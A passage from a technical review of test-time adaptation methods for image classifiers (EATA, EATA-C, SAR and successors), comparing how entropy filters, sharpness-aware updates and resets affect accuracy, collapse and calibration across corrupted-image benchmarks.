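| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The results for fixed resets are within one percentage point of those from 2023, but the results for methods without resets differ more. EATA scored 8.7% on CCC-Hard in 2023 but 0.8% here, below the unadapted model, while ETA's score on CCC-Medium rose from 1.1% to 19.0%. Implementations of EATA differ in which images they use to set its penalty, but this cannot explain the change for ETA, which has no penalty. The point at which a method fails therefore seems to depend on implementation details, although ETA fell below the unadapted model on CCC-Hard in both studies.

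Newer methods also fail on the hardest streams. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that aims to prevent collapse to a single class. In Lim and colleagues' tests with a vision transformer, the method reached 58.0% accuracy on CCC-Medium, compared with 41.7% for the unadapted model. On CCC-Hard it averaged 11.0%, below the unadapted model's 14.8%, and results varied widely between streams.

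ASR replaces the fixed schedule with a measure of how strongly a batch favours a few classes, which Lim and colleagues call prediction concentration:

C_t = Σₖ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ

Here p̂ is the softmax of the batch's average scores. C_t is the negative entropy of p̂, so it rises towards zero as predictions concentrate on one class. ASR resets part of the network when C_t rises above its running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output and resets more layers the further C_t is above that average.

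Unlike average entropy, prediction concentration distinguishes a collapsed model from one that is confident about many different classes. When Lim and colleagues ran ETA on CCC-Hard, the correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. Measuring concentration requires no labels, so it could serve as a warning of collapse during deployment. A batch that actually contains only a few classes would also raise concentration, but the running average adjusts to a lasting imbalance, and Lim and colleagues found that mistaken resets did little harm and could even improve accuracy.

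It is harder to say how much of ASR's advantage comes from the timing of its resets, because ASR also pulls important parameters back towards values from earlier in the stream. When Lim and colleagues replaced only the trigger with a fixed schedule, ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard dropped from 21.4% to 17.2%. But the fixed schedule in that test reset the model every 20,000 steps instead of every 1,000.

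*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when prediction entropy is unusually far from its recent average. On CCC-Medium streams shortened to a million images, accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for fixed resets. Mishra apparently chose the trigger's sensitivity on the same benchmark, which weakens this evidence. The trigger could also miss a slow collapse, because the recent average would fall along with the entropy.

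Long adaptation can also keep improving a model. When Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% on the first round to 35.8% on the last. When they instead repeated four image styles covering 109 classes, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 34.2%, close to the unadapted model's 32.5%. This recurring setting resembles the one that *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* introduced in 2023.

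### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

Press and colleagues also used entropy minimization to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. Entropy minimization tightens clusters of images, so it should change few predictions if the clusters are already compact and many if the images are poorly clustered. The estimate takes four steps.

1. The unadapted model classifies 1,000 of the new images. Each image i gets a number cᵢ between 0 and 1 for the rank of its confidence among them.
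2. The model adapts for 1,000 steps with the method from *RDumb*.
3. The weighted number of label flips, WF, is the sum of cᵢ over all images whose predicted class has changed. A change therefore counts for more if the original prediction was confident.
4. A formula converts this sum into an accuracy in per cent: 0.00036 · WF² − 0.32 · WF + 75.66.

If 400 predictions change and their average rank is 0.25, WF is 100 and the estimated accuracy is 47%. If the average rank is 0.5 instead, WF is 200 and the estimate is 26%. Press and colleagues fitted the formula to clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs with known labels, so the method needs labels once, before deployment.

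The table shows how far the accuracy estimates for a ResNet-50 were from its true accuracy, in percentage points. In the middle column, the estimate is the model's average confidence.

| Dataset | Average confidence | Weighted flips |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 23.2 | 1.9 |
| Infographics from ImageNet-D | 54.1 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.1 | 21.6 |
| NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's classes | 50.3 | 18.1 |
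| Average of 23 datasets | 26.0 | 5.75 |

The best competing method, which compares the model's outputs on new and familiar images, had an average error of 8.17 points.

Label flips would give a useful warning on the infographics, where they predicted accuracy nearly correctly even though confidence was a very poor guide to it. They work less well when wrong predictions are stable. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 gets almost no photograph right, and the method's estimate was off by 21.6 points, so it must have estimated an accuracy of about 22%. A classifier that relies on the background in Waterbirds might also keep its wrong predictions during adaptation, although Press and colleagues did not test this.

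Label flips also cannot show whether adaptation is helping, because they estimate the accuracy of the unadapted model. Many predictions flip when Tent collapses, as on severe fog, but also when it corrects errors, as on severe Gaussian noise. Updates should stop only in the case of collapse. Prediction concentration would distinguish the two cases, since a collapsed model assigns most inputs to one class, but it would miss confident errors spread evenly over the classes.

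The estimate also needs enough steps. In a test on ten of the datasets, 500 steps worked slightly better than 1,000, but with only 50 steps the average error rose from 4.1 to 10.1 points. The method also depends on predictions changing. On CIFAR-10-C, where Tent is stable, Press and colleagues saw at most about five flips per dataset, and even on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images the estimate was off by 16.6 points.

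## EATA: leaving uncertain images out of the update

EATA, which lasted longer than Tent on the long streams, updates the model only on images with low-entropy predictions. Niu and colleagues designed it in 2022 on the assumption that these predictions are more reliable. Leaving the other images out of the update also saves computation.

### How EATA computes an update

EATA changes the same parameters as Tent, the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. Each batch goes through five steps.

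1. The model predicts a class for every image, and EATA computes the entropy H of each prediction.
2. EATA drops every image whose entropy is not below E₀ = 0.4 log C. This threshold is 2.76 for 1,000 classes and 0.92 for ten.
3. It also drops images whose class probabilities closely resemble m, a running average of the predictions used in earlier updates.
4. Each remaining image gets the weight exp(E₀ − H).
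5. EATA takes one gradient step on the weighted entropy plus a penalty for moving important parameters.

With 1,000 classes, an image with an entropy of 1.0 gets a weight of exp(1.76), or 5.8. At an entropy of 2.5 the weight is exp(0.26), or 1.3, and at 3.0 the image is left out of the update. The threshold still lets through some very uncertain predictions, such as one split evenly among 15 classes, which has an entropy of 2.71. SAR uses the same threshold, and so do the EATA runs in *Later Is Better* (October 2026).

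The running average in step 3 changes after each update:

m ← 0.1 · ȳ + 0.9 · m

Here ȳ is the average prediction for the images just used. EATA compares each new prediction with m by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they have no class in common. It drops the image if the similarity reaches 0.05 on ImageNet or 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

Niu and colleagues added this filter to save computation, since similar predictions produce similar gradients. It may also counteract prediction bias. Suppose m gives 25% to "geyser", as the predictions on severe fog did, and spreads the rest thinly over the other classes. A confident "geyser" prediction then has a similarity to m of almost 1, so the filter removes it, while it keeps a confident prediction of nearly any other class because the similarity is close to 0.

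### The penalty on important parameters

Adapting to damaged images can make a model worse on clean ones. EATA therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is a parameter's original value, ωᵢ is its importance, and λ is 2,000 on ImageNet. Suppose one parameter has an importance of 0.01 and another 0.0001. Moving the first by 0.05 adds 0.05 to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0005, so the penalty restricts the second much less.

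EATA measures each parameter's importance by its Fisher information, which is how sensitive the model's predictions are to that parameter. It estimates this once, before adaptation, from unlabelled images that resemble the training data. The original model predicts a class for each image, and EATA treats that prediction as the label. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary classification loss for each parameter, squares it and averages over the images. EATA uses 2,000 images by default, but accuracy was stable with 300 or more.

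As Niu and colleagues intended, the penalty kept accuracy on clean photographs close to the original when they ran EATA through all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 without a reset. Average accuracy on the corrupted images was 48.0%, compared with 47.8% when they reset the model before each corruption. With resets but without the penalty, it was 48.1%, so the penalty did not improve accuracy on corrupted images in this test. It mattered more on the longer CCC streams, where EATA collapsed without it.

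Niu and colleagues objected to their own penalty in the 2023 paper that introduced SAR, noting that someone who receives only a trained model may have no images from the original distribution for estimating the importances.

### The experiments behind the filters

In tests on images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, Niu and colleagues found that low-entropy images help adaptation more than high-entropy ones. They sorted the images by entropy and used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 on different shares of them, starting from either the lowest or the highest entropies. They measured accuracy on all the images each time. They suggest that very uncertain images can do harm because their gradients are unreliable.

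The EATA paper chose its entropy threshold by testing values from 0.20 to 0.55 times log C on Gaussian noise at severity 5. Accuracy was best between 0.40 and 0.50. Lower thresholds left too few images to learn from, and higher ones included images that produced harmful gradients. The paper uses 0.40 because it requires the fewest gradient computations within the best range.

The next experiment added the parts one at a time, again on 50,000 photographs with Gaussian noise. The image counts include only the images that contributed to the updates.

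| Method | Error, severity 3 | Images used, severity 3 | Error, severity 5 | Images used, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 45.3% | 50,000 | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| With the entropy filter and weights | 43.0% | 37,943 | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| With the similarity filter as well | 42.6% | 29,051 | 65.0% | 19,121 |

The entropy filter and weights account for most of the gain, which is larger at severity 5, where more predictions are uncertain. The similarity filter mainly reduces the number of images used in the update. Running time fell proportionally less, because the selected images went through the network twice, first with the whole batch to compute entropies and then without the rest of the batch to compute gradients. In one run, EATA took 102 seconds and Tent took 113.

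EATA's weights are always above one, so they also make the steps larger. Niu and colleagues tested whether raising Tent's learning rate would give the same improvement. At severity 3, a fourfold increase cut Tent's error from 45.3% to 43.9%, about half of EATA's improvement. At severity 5, the same increase raised the error from 71.6% to 72.2%, and a tenfold increase raised it to 87.1%. Larger steps therefore explain part of EATA's gain on moderate noise but none of it on severe noise.

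The experiment doesn't separate the effect of dropping uncertain images from that of weighting the others. The DeYO paper's ablation suggests that weighting matters more, because an entropy filter without weights raised average accuracy at severity 5 by only 1.2 points.

EATA's largest improvement over Tent was on reduced contrast at severity 5, where EATA reached 44.3% accuracy and Tent reached 25.1%. Tent's entropy updates had added only one point to the gain from new normalization statistics. Entropy minimization could evidently still use information in the low-contrast images, but not when every image was weighted equally.

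### Mixed corruptions, sorted classes and single images

EATA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalization from 39.8% to 52.6% on the stream that mixes all 15 corruptions at severity 3. At severity 5, where Tent collapsed, EATA was still more accurate than the unadapted model.

The table adds two other difficult streams and two other networks. The first row is from 2022, and the rest are from Niu and colleagues' 2023 tests. The corruptions are at severity 5.

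| Network and stream | Unadapted | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization: mixed corruptions | 18.0% | 2.3% | 26.6% |
| Same network: sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Same network: one image per batch | 18.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization: mixed corruptions | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.1% |
| Same network: sorted by class | 30.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% |
| Same network: one image per batch | 30.6% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
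| Vision transformer: mixed corruptions | 29.9% | 16.5% | 55.7% |
| Same network: sorted by class | 29.9% | 47.3% | 49.9% |
| Same network: one image per batch | 29.9% | 47.7% | 46.6% |

With batch normalization, EATA failed completely when images arrived sorted by class or one at a time. Its filters act only on the final predictions, after the normalization layers have distorted the features. When every image in a batch shows a dog, subtracting the batch average also removes much of what dogs have in common. EATA did not fail completely with group or layer normalization, which suggests that batch statistics were the main cause.

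When images arrive one at a time, EATA can keep the last 32 or 64 and compute the statistics over them together with the new one. In Niu and colleagues' test on severe Gaussian noise, this raised the accuracy of EATA without its penalty from 0.1% to 30.8% with 32 stored images and 32.4% with 64. It would probably not help when images arrive sorted by class, because the stored images would mostly show the same class too.

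The averages also hide failures on networks without batch normalization. On low-contrast images sorted by class, EATA lowered the transformer's accuracy from 43.9% to 21.7%, while Tent raised it to 66.1%. SAR's reset, a safeguard against complete collapse, doesn't remove EATA's other weaknesses on sorted classes. When *Adapt in the Wild* added the reset to EATA on the group-normalized ResNet-50, average accuracy rose only from 31.6% to 32.9%.

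### Two later results on CIFAR-10-C

Guha Majumdar and Saha found in 2026 that EATA improved accuracy hardly more than recomputing the normalization statistics alone. Averaged over the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, the gain was 12.25 points for EATA, 12.17 for recomputed statistics alone and 13.29 for Tent. They conclude that filtering out unreliable images can restrict adaptation so much that it nearly stops.

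The more likely cause is the similarity filter. Guha Majumdar and Saha set its limit to 0.05, the value for ImageNet, instead of the 0.4 that Niu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. If the running average is even over C classes, the cosine similarity of a prediction p is

1 / (√C · ‖p‖)

where ‖p‖ is the length of the vector of probabilities, at most 1. With ten classes, the similarity is therefore at least 0.32, even for a completely confident prediction. The classes in CIFAR-10-C are equally common and the batches had 200 images, so the average was probably close to even. After the first batch, the filter would then have dropped nearly every image. The penalty was also 2,000 times as strong as in Niu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

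The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports a better result for EATA, apparently on the same images at severity 5. The average error was 43.5% for the unadapted model, 20.7% for Tent and 17.8% for EATA. Guha Majumdar and Saha's unadapted network also had an error of 43.5%, and new statistics alone reduced it to 20.4%. Their EATA result is therefore weak evidence of how EATA performs with suitable settings, but it does show how easily a threshold can switch adaptation off.

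### Confident errors keep the largest weights

EATA's entropy filter helps only if low-entropy predictions are more likely to be correct. A wrong prediction with an entropy of 0.1 gets a weight of 14.3, which is 11 times the weight of a correct prediction with an entropy of 2.5. The entropy gradient shrinks as a prediction nears certainty, so the most confident errors affect the update less than their weights alone would imply. But a moderately confident error can have a large gradient and a large weight.

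In the one-feature example with a shift of 3, EATA's entropy filter makes matters worse. With two classes, it removes predictions below about 92% confidence. Class A images that the classifier wrongly assigns to B then make up an even larger share of the remaining images near the boundary. With EATA's entropy filter and weights, wrong predictions push the boundary down almost six times as strongly as correct ones push it up, compared with 2.8 times for Tent. The similarity filter could counteract this by dropping predictions of the majority class, but only with a threshold suited to two classes.

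EATA also computes entropies with the adapting model, so as that model becomes more confident in its mistakes, more of them pass the filter. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) reports a similar decline on a stream of corrupted CIFAR-100 images mixed with textures outside the model's classes. A filter using the adapting model's confidence sorted the images well for about 300 batches, then accumulated errors made it much less accurate. The paper's remedy includes filtering with a running average of the model's parameters, which changes more slowly.

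### Whether uncertain images also help

The sorted-subset experiment shows only that low-entropy images help more than high-entropy ones, so uncertain images may still be useful. Press and colleagues' exclusion experiment suggested that a model can improve without the images that are easiest for it. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that reduces the influence of uncertain images instead of dropping them.

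In a test on ImageNet photographs with severe Gaussian noise, EATA adapted a group-normalized ResNet-50 one image at a time. It updated the model on only about 20% of the images and discarded the rest. Adaptation is therefore slow at first, and some classes may never contribute to the updates.

REALM keeps EATA's similarity filter but replaces the entropy threshold with a smooth function. It multiplies each image's entropy gradient by a factor proportional to

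(1 + H / (s(2 − a)))^(a/2 − 1)

On ImageNet, the scale s starts at EATA's threshold of 2.76, and the shape a starts at 0.15. The method adjusts both during adaptation. The table compares how strongly each method weights an image's gradient, relative to the weight it gives an image with an entropy of 1.0.

| Entropy | Tent | EATA | REALM, starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
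| 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |

At severity 5, with one image per update, REALM averaged 37.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C and EATA averaged 36.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, a smaller group-normalized network reached 77.5% with REALM and 73.3% with EATA. Under severe Gaussian noise, REALM was more accurate than EATA on three of four ImageNet networks, including ConvNeXt (54.8% against 48.5%), but less accurate on a Swin transformer (36.0% against 38.5%).

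The comparison supports using uncertain images, but REALM also weights confident images differently, adjusts its own loss and has no Fisher penalty, so these differences may explain part of the result. With one image per update, dropping an image also means skipping the update, whereas a batch of 64 usually still contains some images that pass the filter.

*POEM* (2025), unrelated to Bar and colleagues' method of the same name, searches for useful images that earlier filters miss. The paper reports that some of these images have accurate predicted labels and informative gradients, but that entropy alone doesn't distinguish them from less useful ones. Some images with very confident predictions, by contrast, produce gradients too small to teach the model much. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that selecting by confidence may discard useful hard images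 when confidence is poorly calibrated.

Niu and colleagues' finding justifies giving uncertain images less weight when the loss is entropy. It provides weaker support for a sharp cutoff and no support for treating every image with entropy below the cutoff as reliable.

### EATA-C: agreement instead of confidence

EATA's successor, EATA-C, changes the loss. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method to correct the overconfidence that entropy minimization causes. EATA-C compares the full network with a smaller version of itself.

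1. The full network makes its predictions, and EATA's two filters select images as before.
2. EATA-C randomly skips some of the network's layers, which gives a sub-network, and runs the selected images through it.
3. The main loss is the KL divergence between the sub-network's prediction and a mixture of both predictions. It trains the sub-network to agree with the full network.
4. If both predict the same class, a second term lowers the entropy of the sub-network's prediction. If they disagree, it raises the entropy.
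5. The Fisher penalty stays in place.

Suppose the full network predicts "terrier" for a blurred dog and the sub-network predicts "spaniel". Even if the image passes the entropy filter, the second term makes the model less confident about it. The networks share parameters, so training the sub-network also changes the full one.

Tan and colleagues ran EATA and EATA-C through the 15 corruptions at severity 5 without resetting the models between corruptions. They reset Tent for each corruption because it would otherwise have collapsed. Each cell lists average accuracy, then calibration error in percentage points.

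| Method | ResNet-50, batch normalization | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.9% / 12.6 | 39.8% / 7.5 |
| New statistics only | 33.7% / 2.7 | not applicable |
| Tent, with resets | 43.1% / 8.5 | 53.9% / 8.8 |
| EATA | 48.4% / 14.3 | 62.6% / 14.6 |
| EATA-C | 49.5% / 5.7 | 66.7% / 5.1 |

EATA improved accuracy but was more overconfident than Tent on average. Part of the difference comes from the missing resets. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the sequence, EATA's calibration error on the ResNet-50 was 10.5 points and Tent's was 11.7. By the time EATA reached the low-contrast images, its calibration error had risen to 18.6 points. EATA-C avoided most of this increase, although using new statistics alone still gave better calibration on the ResNet-50.

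With EATA-C's new loss, the filters no longer improve accuracy or calibration. On severe Gaussian noise, EATA's entropy filter and weights had raised the transformer's accuracy from 33.4% with Tent to 49.6%. (The table with these figures names a ResNet-50, but they match the transformer's results.) With EATA-C's loss, the transformer averaged 65.9% over all corruptions with both filters and 66.4% without them, and its calibration error was 3.3 points with them and 2.6 without. The filters still cut the number of images used for updates by about a third. Uncertain images therefore seem to do harm mainly when the loss makes the model more confident about them, and less when it increases agreement between predictions.

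EATA-C needs sub-networks that still make sensible predictions, so Tan and colleagues used networks trained with randomly skipped layers. The full network and a sub-network can also agree on a wrong label. If both label a waterbird as a landbird because of the forest behind it, the main loss does little to correct the error, and the second term makes the wrong prediction more confident.

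## SAR and its successors: making adaptation resist collapse

EATA protects a model mainly by restricting which images can update it. SAR (Niu et al., 2023) keeps EATA's entropy threshold but also changes the update rule so that a bad update does less damage. If the model still seems to have collapsed, SAR restores its original parameters.

SAR's design follows from comparing entropy with gradient norm for individual images. Many images with very large gradients also have high entropy, so an entropy threshold removes them. Others have large gradients despite low entropy, so the threshold keeps them. Niu and colleagues could not filter by gradient norm directly because its scale differs between networks and corruptions, whereas entropy always lies between zero and log C for C classes.

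### How SAR computes an update

1. The model predicts a class for each image. SAR leaves out images whose entropy exceeds 0.4 log C.
2. It computes the gradient g of the entropy for the remaining images.
3. It finds the small parameter change that raises entropy most, ε = ρ · g/‖g‖, where ρ is 0.05.
4. It computes the gradient again at θ + ε and applies it to the original parameters: θ ← θ − η∇H(θ + ε).
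5. It updates a running average of entropy, e ← 0.9e + 0.1H, and restores the original parameters if e falls below 0.2.

Steps 3 and 4 are sharpness-aware minimization, a technique from ordinary training with labels. The aim is to minimize the highest entropy found anywhere within a distance ρ of the current parameters. For a small change ε, entropy rises by about ε · g, which is largest when ε points along g. The rise is then ρ‖g‖, so SAR approximately minimizes

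H(θ) + ρ‖∇H(θ)‖

Suppose the model had only two parameters and the entropy gradient was (3, 4), with a norm of 5. The change ε is then (0.03, 0.04), and it raises entropy by about 0.25. With a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), ε is the same but entropy rises by only about 0.025. SAR therefore steers the model toward flat regions, where small parameter changes hardly affect the entropy.

Step 5 treats very low entropy as a sign of failure, although the loss rewards low entropy. If the running average is 1.0 and every later prediction is completely certain, the average falls below 0.2 after 16 updates. Entropy alone cannot distinguish a collapsed model from one that has become confident about many different classes, so the threshold is a guess about which is more likely.

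SAR also changes fewer layers than Tent. It freezes the last of the four layer groups in a ResNet-50 and the last three blocks of a vision transformer, because changes near the output affect predictions more strongly.

The second gradient adds little time when the filter removes most images. On severe Gaussian noise, SAR used 12,710 of 50,000 images and took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent. The difference was larger in 2026 tests by Nielen and colleagues, which used a ResNet-50 and one image per update. SAR took 1,349 seconds per corruption and Tent took 737.

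Capping the gradient norm is a simpler way to limit bad updates, but the cap is harder to set than SAR's ρ. When Niu and colleagues tested a transformer on inputs with severe shot noise, the model still collapsed with a cap of 1.0. A cap of 0.1 prevented the collapse, but accuracy hardly rose above that of the unadapted model. With SAR, accuracy in the same test was between 47.2% and 47.7% for the tested values of ρ from 0.03 to 0.1.

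### What each part contributes

Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on ImageNet-C images at severity 5, sorted by class. The ResNet-50 in this table uses group normalization, and the transformer uses layer normalization.

| Network and corruption | Entropy minimization | With filter | With sharpness as well | With resets as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 3.2% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 33.6% |
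| ResNet-50, fog | 2.6% | 2.4% | 49.3% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50, zoom blur | 24.4% | 14.5% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50, snow | 17.9% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50, elastic distortion | 8.2% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, average of all 15 | 24.6% | 31.7% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Transformer, shot noise | 1.9% | 35.7% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Transformer, snow | 10.1% | 13.3% | 19.7% | 49.1% |
| Transformer, frost | 14.7% | 21.4% | 22.1% | 48.3% |
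| Transformer, average of all 15 | 47.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 58.2% |

The filter prevents the ResNet-50's collapse on all three kinds of noise, but it doesn't help on fog and makes results on zoom blur worse. Sharpness-aware minimization prevents the collapse on fog, which alone accounts for more than half of its average gain. On most other corruptions, it changes accuracy by less than a percentage point. It seems to help mainly by preventing collapse on particular corruptions rather than by improving adaptation in general.

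The transformer's average gain from resets comes entirely from snow and frost. According to *Adapt in the Wild*, the 2025 extension of the SAR paper, SAR's reset took effect only three times across all experiments. Those three cases are probably snow and frost in this table and frost in a separate test with one image per update, where the reset raised the transformer's accuracy from 40.9% to 50.7%.

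A reset is a weak remedy on its own. When Niu and colleagues added one to Tent on the ResNet-50, average accuracy rose from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the unadapted model's 30.6%. On fog, accuracy rose from 1.8% to 8.9%, while the unadapted model reached 33.6%. The reset takes effect only once the model is nearly certain of its wrong predictions, and the model can then collapse again in the same way.

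How much each component contributes also depends on the test stream. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions, the filter raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 33.5% to 38.1%, and the search for flat regions added only 0.1 points. Even 33.5% is far above the 13.4% they reported for Tent on such a stream. If the ablation used SAR's choice of layers throughout, the frozen layers may explain much of this difference, and part of SAR's advantage over Tent would come from which layers it updates rather than from the filter or the search for flat regions.

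### Where SAR ends below the unadapted model

On the images sorted by class, SAR improved the transformer on all 15 corruptions, but the ResNet-50 did worse with SAR than without adaptation on snow, elastic distortion, frost and defocus blur. The table adds SAR's results with one image per update and the classes in random order. The figures come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those in the ablation.

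| Corruption, severity 5 | Unadapted ResNet-50 | SAR, sorted by class | SAR, one image per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40.4% | 23.9% | 44.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 18.7% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Fog | 33.6% | 50.1% | 25.7% |
| Frost | 47.4% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| Defocus blur | 19.7% | 19.2% | 18.4% |

Whether SAR helps depends on how the images arrive as well as on the corruption. SAR lowers accuracy on snow only when the images arrive sorted by class, and on fog only when they arrive one at a time.

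SAR lowers accuracy in both streams on elastic distortion, which bends the image locally. The objects remain recognizable, since DDA reached 37.3% on the same images. DDA uses a generative model to make each image look more like the training images and leaves the classifier unchanged. SAR's resets made no difference, presumably because the running average stayed above 0.2. A model can thus lose more than half its accuracy without becoming confident enough to trigger a reset.

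The losses nearly disappear at lower severity. At severity 3, with images sorted by class, SAR raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy from 54.1% to 59.9%. Accuracy fell only on the frost corruption, by half a point.

### Why a flat minimum does not correct a wrong label

In a flat region, a small parameter change has little effect on the entropies and usually little on the predictions. If a few images cause a bad update, the model still works, and later batches can correct it. This plausibly explains the result on fog. Niu and colleagues also found that plain entropy minimization made gradients grow suddenly on severe shot noise, while the filter and the sharpness step together kept them within their normal range.

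This protection helps when updates conflict with one another, but not when they consistently point the wrong way. In the one-feature example with a shift of 3, entropy minimization moves the boundary down from zero, away from its best position. SAR first moves the boundary up by 0.05, the direction that raises entropy, and computes the gradient there. At 0.05, average entropy still increases as the boundary moves up, so the update still moves the boundary down. To reverse the update, the first step would have to be about 20 times as large, enough to carry the boundary past the peak in average entropy at about x = 1.

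The collapsed state is also flat, because the entropy gradient nearly vanishes there. Sharpness-aware minimization can make collapse less likely, but it doesn't help a collapsed model recover, so SAR needs a separate reset.

Like entropy itself, the flatness of an entropy minimum doesn't depend on the labels. Reversing the sign of every score in a two-class model swaps its predictions but leaves their entropies unchanged, both at the current parameters and at all nearby ones. A classifier that is always right can therefore have as flat a minimum as one that is always wrong. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, SAR lowered worst-group accuracy about as much as Tent did.

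The filter may also work for a different reason from the one that motivated SAR. Nielen and colleagues found that images with large initial gradients did no particular harm. They suggest that filtering helps because entropy is highest near the decision boundary, where many images are misclassified when two clusters have merged. Leaving these images out removes many wrong predictions from the update and creates a gap along the boundary, which may help the clusters separate.

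That explanation holds only if most of the misclassified images lie near the boundary. When many lie further away, as in the one-feature example with a shift of 3, filtering makes the push in the wrong direction relatively stronger, as it did for EATA.

### SAR on drawings

Niu and colleagues tested SAR on corruption and on one kind of semantic shift, a change in how objects look. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-R and on VisDA-2021, whose images vary in style, texture, viewpoint and corruption. The images arrived sorted by class.

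| Dataset and network | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 40.8% | 41.7% | 40.9% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-R, transformer | 43.1% | 45.2% | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| VisDA-2021, ResNet-50 | 43.7% | 42.8% | 40.9% | 44.1% |
| VisDA-2021, transformer | 44.3% | 49.1% | 49.0% | 52.0% |

SAR did best in every row, but on the ResNet-50 it gained only 2.1 and 0.4 points over no adaptation. It helped the transformer much more on the same drawings. With one image per update, Tent lowered the transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-R to 40.5%, while SAR raised it to 53.1%.

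These averages show that SAR helps with more than synthetic corruptions. They don't establish whether it would work on the infographics and quick line drawings of ImageNet-D, where entropy minimization made a much stronger network worse.

### A re-run in June 2026

Nielen and colleagues re-ran SAR and several later methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5 to compare them with DSBR, which weights each predicted class equally. The table shows average accuracy for the ResNet-50 with group normalization. In the standard test, images with one corruption arrive in random order, 64 at a time. The DSBR row uses the longer of its two memories, with α = 0.99.

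| Method | Standard | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions | One image per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| SAR | 36.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 35.8% |
| DeYO | 44.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| ROID | 46.8% | 2.7% | 37.6% | 0.1% |
| DSBR | 49.7% | 46.8% | 43.0% | 41.6% |

In the standard test, SAR gains 5.3 points over the unadapted model and DSBR gains 18.3. With one image per update, DeYO overtakes DSBR, SAR rises from fourth to third, and ROID falls from second to chance level. On the vision transformer, the order with one image per update is the same: 61.8% for DeYO, 58.2% for DSBR, 56.2% for SAR and 51.7% for Tent.

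DSBR has to estimate how often the model predicts each class, which is harder from single images. DeYO loses less accuracy because it scores each image separately, by how much shuffling the image changes the model's prediction. But DeYO's results varied more between runs. For the standard test, Nielen and colleagues report margins (two standard deviations over three runs) of 4.9 points for DeYO, 3.0 for SAR and 0.1 for DSBR.

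ROID's results depend even more on the stream. With images sorted by class, it scored 2.7% on the ResNet-50 but 86.4% on the transformer, up from 64.6% in random order. ROID corrects its predictions for the mix of classes, so on the transformer it probably benefits from neighbouring images sharing a class. The 86.4% mostly measures how well the method uses the order of the images.

SAR's scores on the ResNet-50 in the re-run are close to those from 2023, but Tent's are not. On the stream of mixed corruptions, Tent rose from 13.4% in 2023 to 32.1% in the re-run, while SAR went from 38.3% to 38.5%, so SAR's lead shrank from 24.9 points to 6.4. Nielen and colleagues attribute their higher results to how they installed the software packages. If they are right, small differences in software can decide whether Tent collapses, and another method's lead over Tent may depend more on the software setup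 than on the method itself.

The re-run has its own bias, because the people who ran it also designed DSBR. They used the default settings for the other methods but reported two settings for DSBR. At its default setting of α = 0.9, DSBR scored 38.2% on the sorted images, almost the same as SAR.

### SAR²: penalizing signs of collapse in the features

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR into SAR², which keeps SAR's filter and sharpness step and adds two penalties to the loss. Both penalties use the D features that the network computes for each image before its last layer.

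The first penalty concerns redundancy, which measures how strongly different features rise and fall together:

R = 1/(D − 1) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j across the images. For two features, R rises from 0.02 at a correlation of 0.1 to 1.62 at a correlation of 0.9, where the second feature adds little information beyond the first.

The second penalty concerns inequity, which measures whether the classifier favours some classes. It averages the features of many images and computes the class probabilities p′ for this average:

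I = log C − H(p′)

An average over all classes should not resemble any one class much more than the others, so p′ should be nearly uniform. With three classes, the inequity is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and 0.70 for probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

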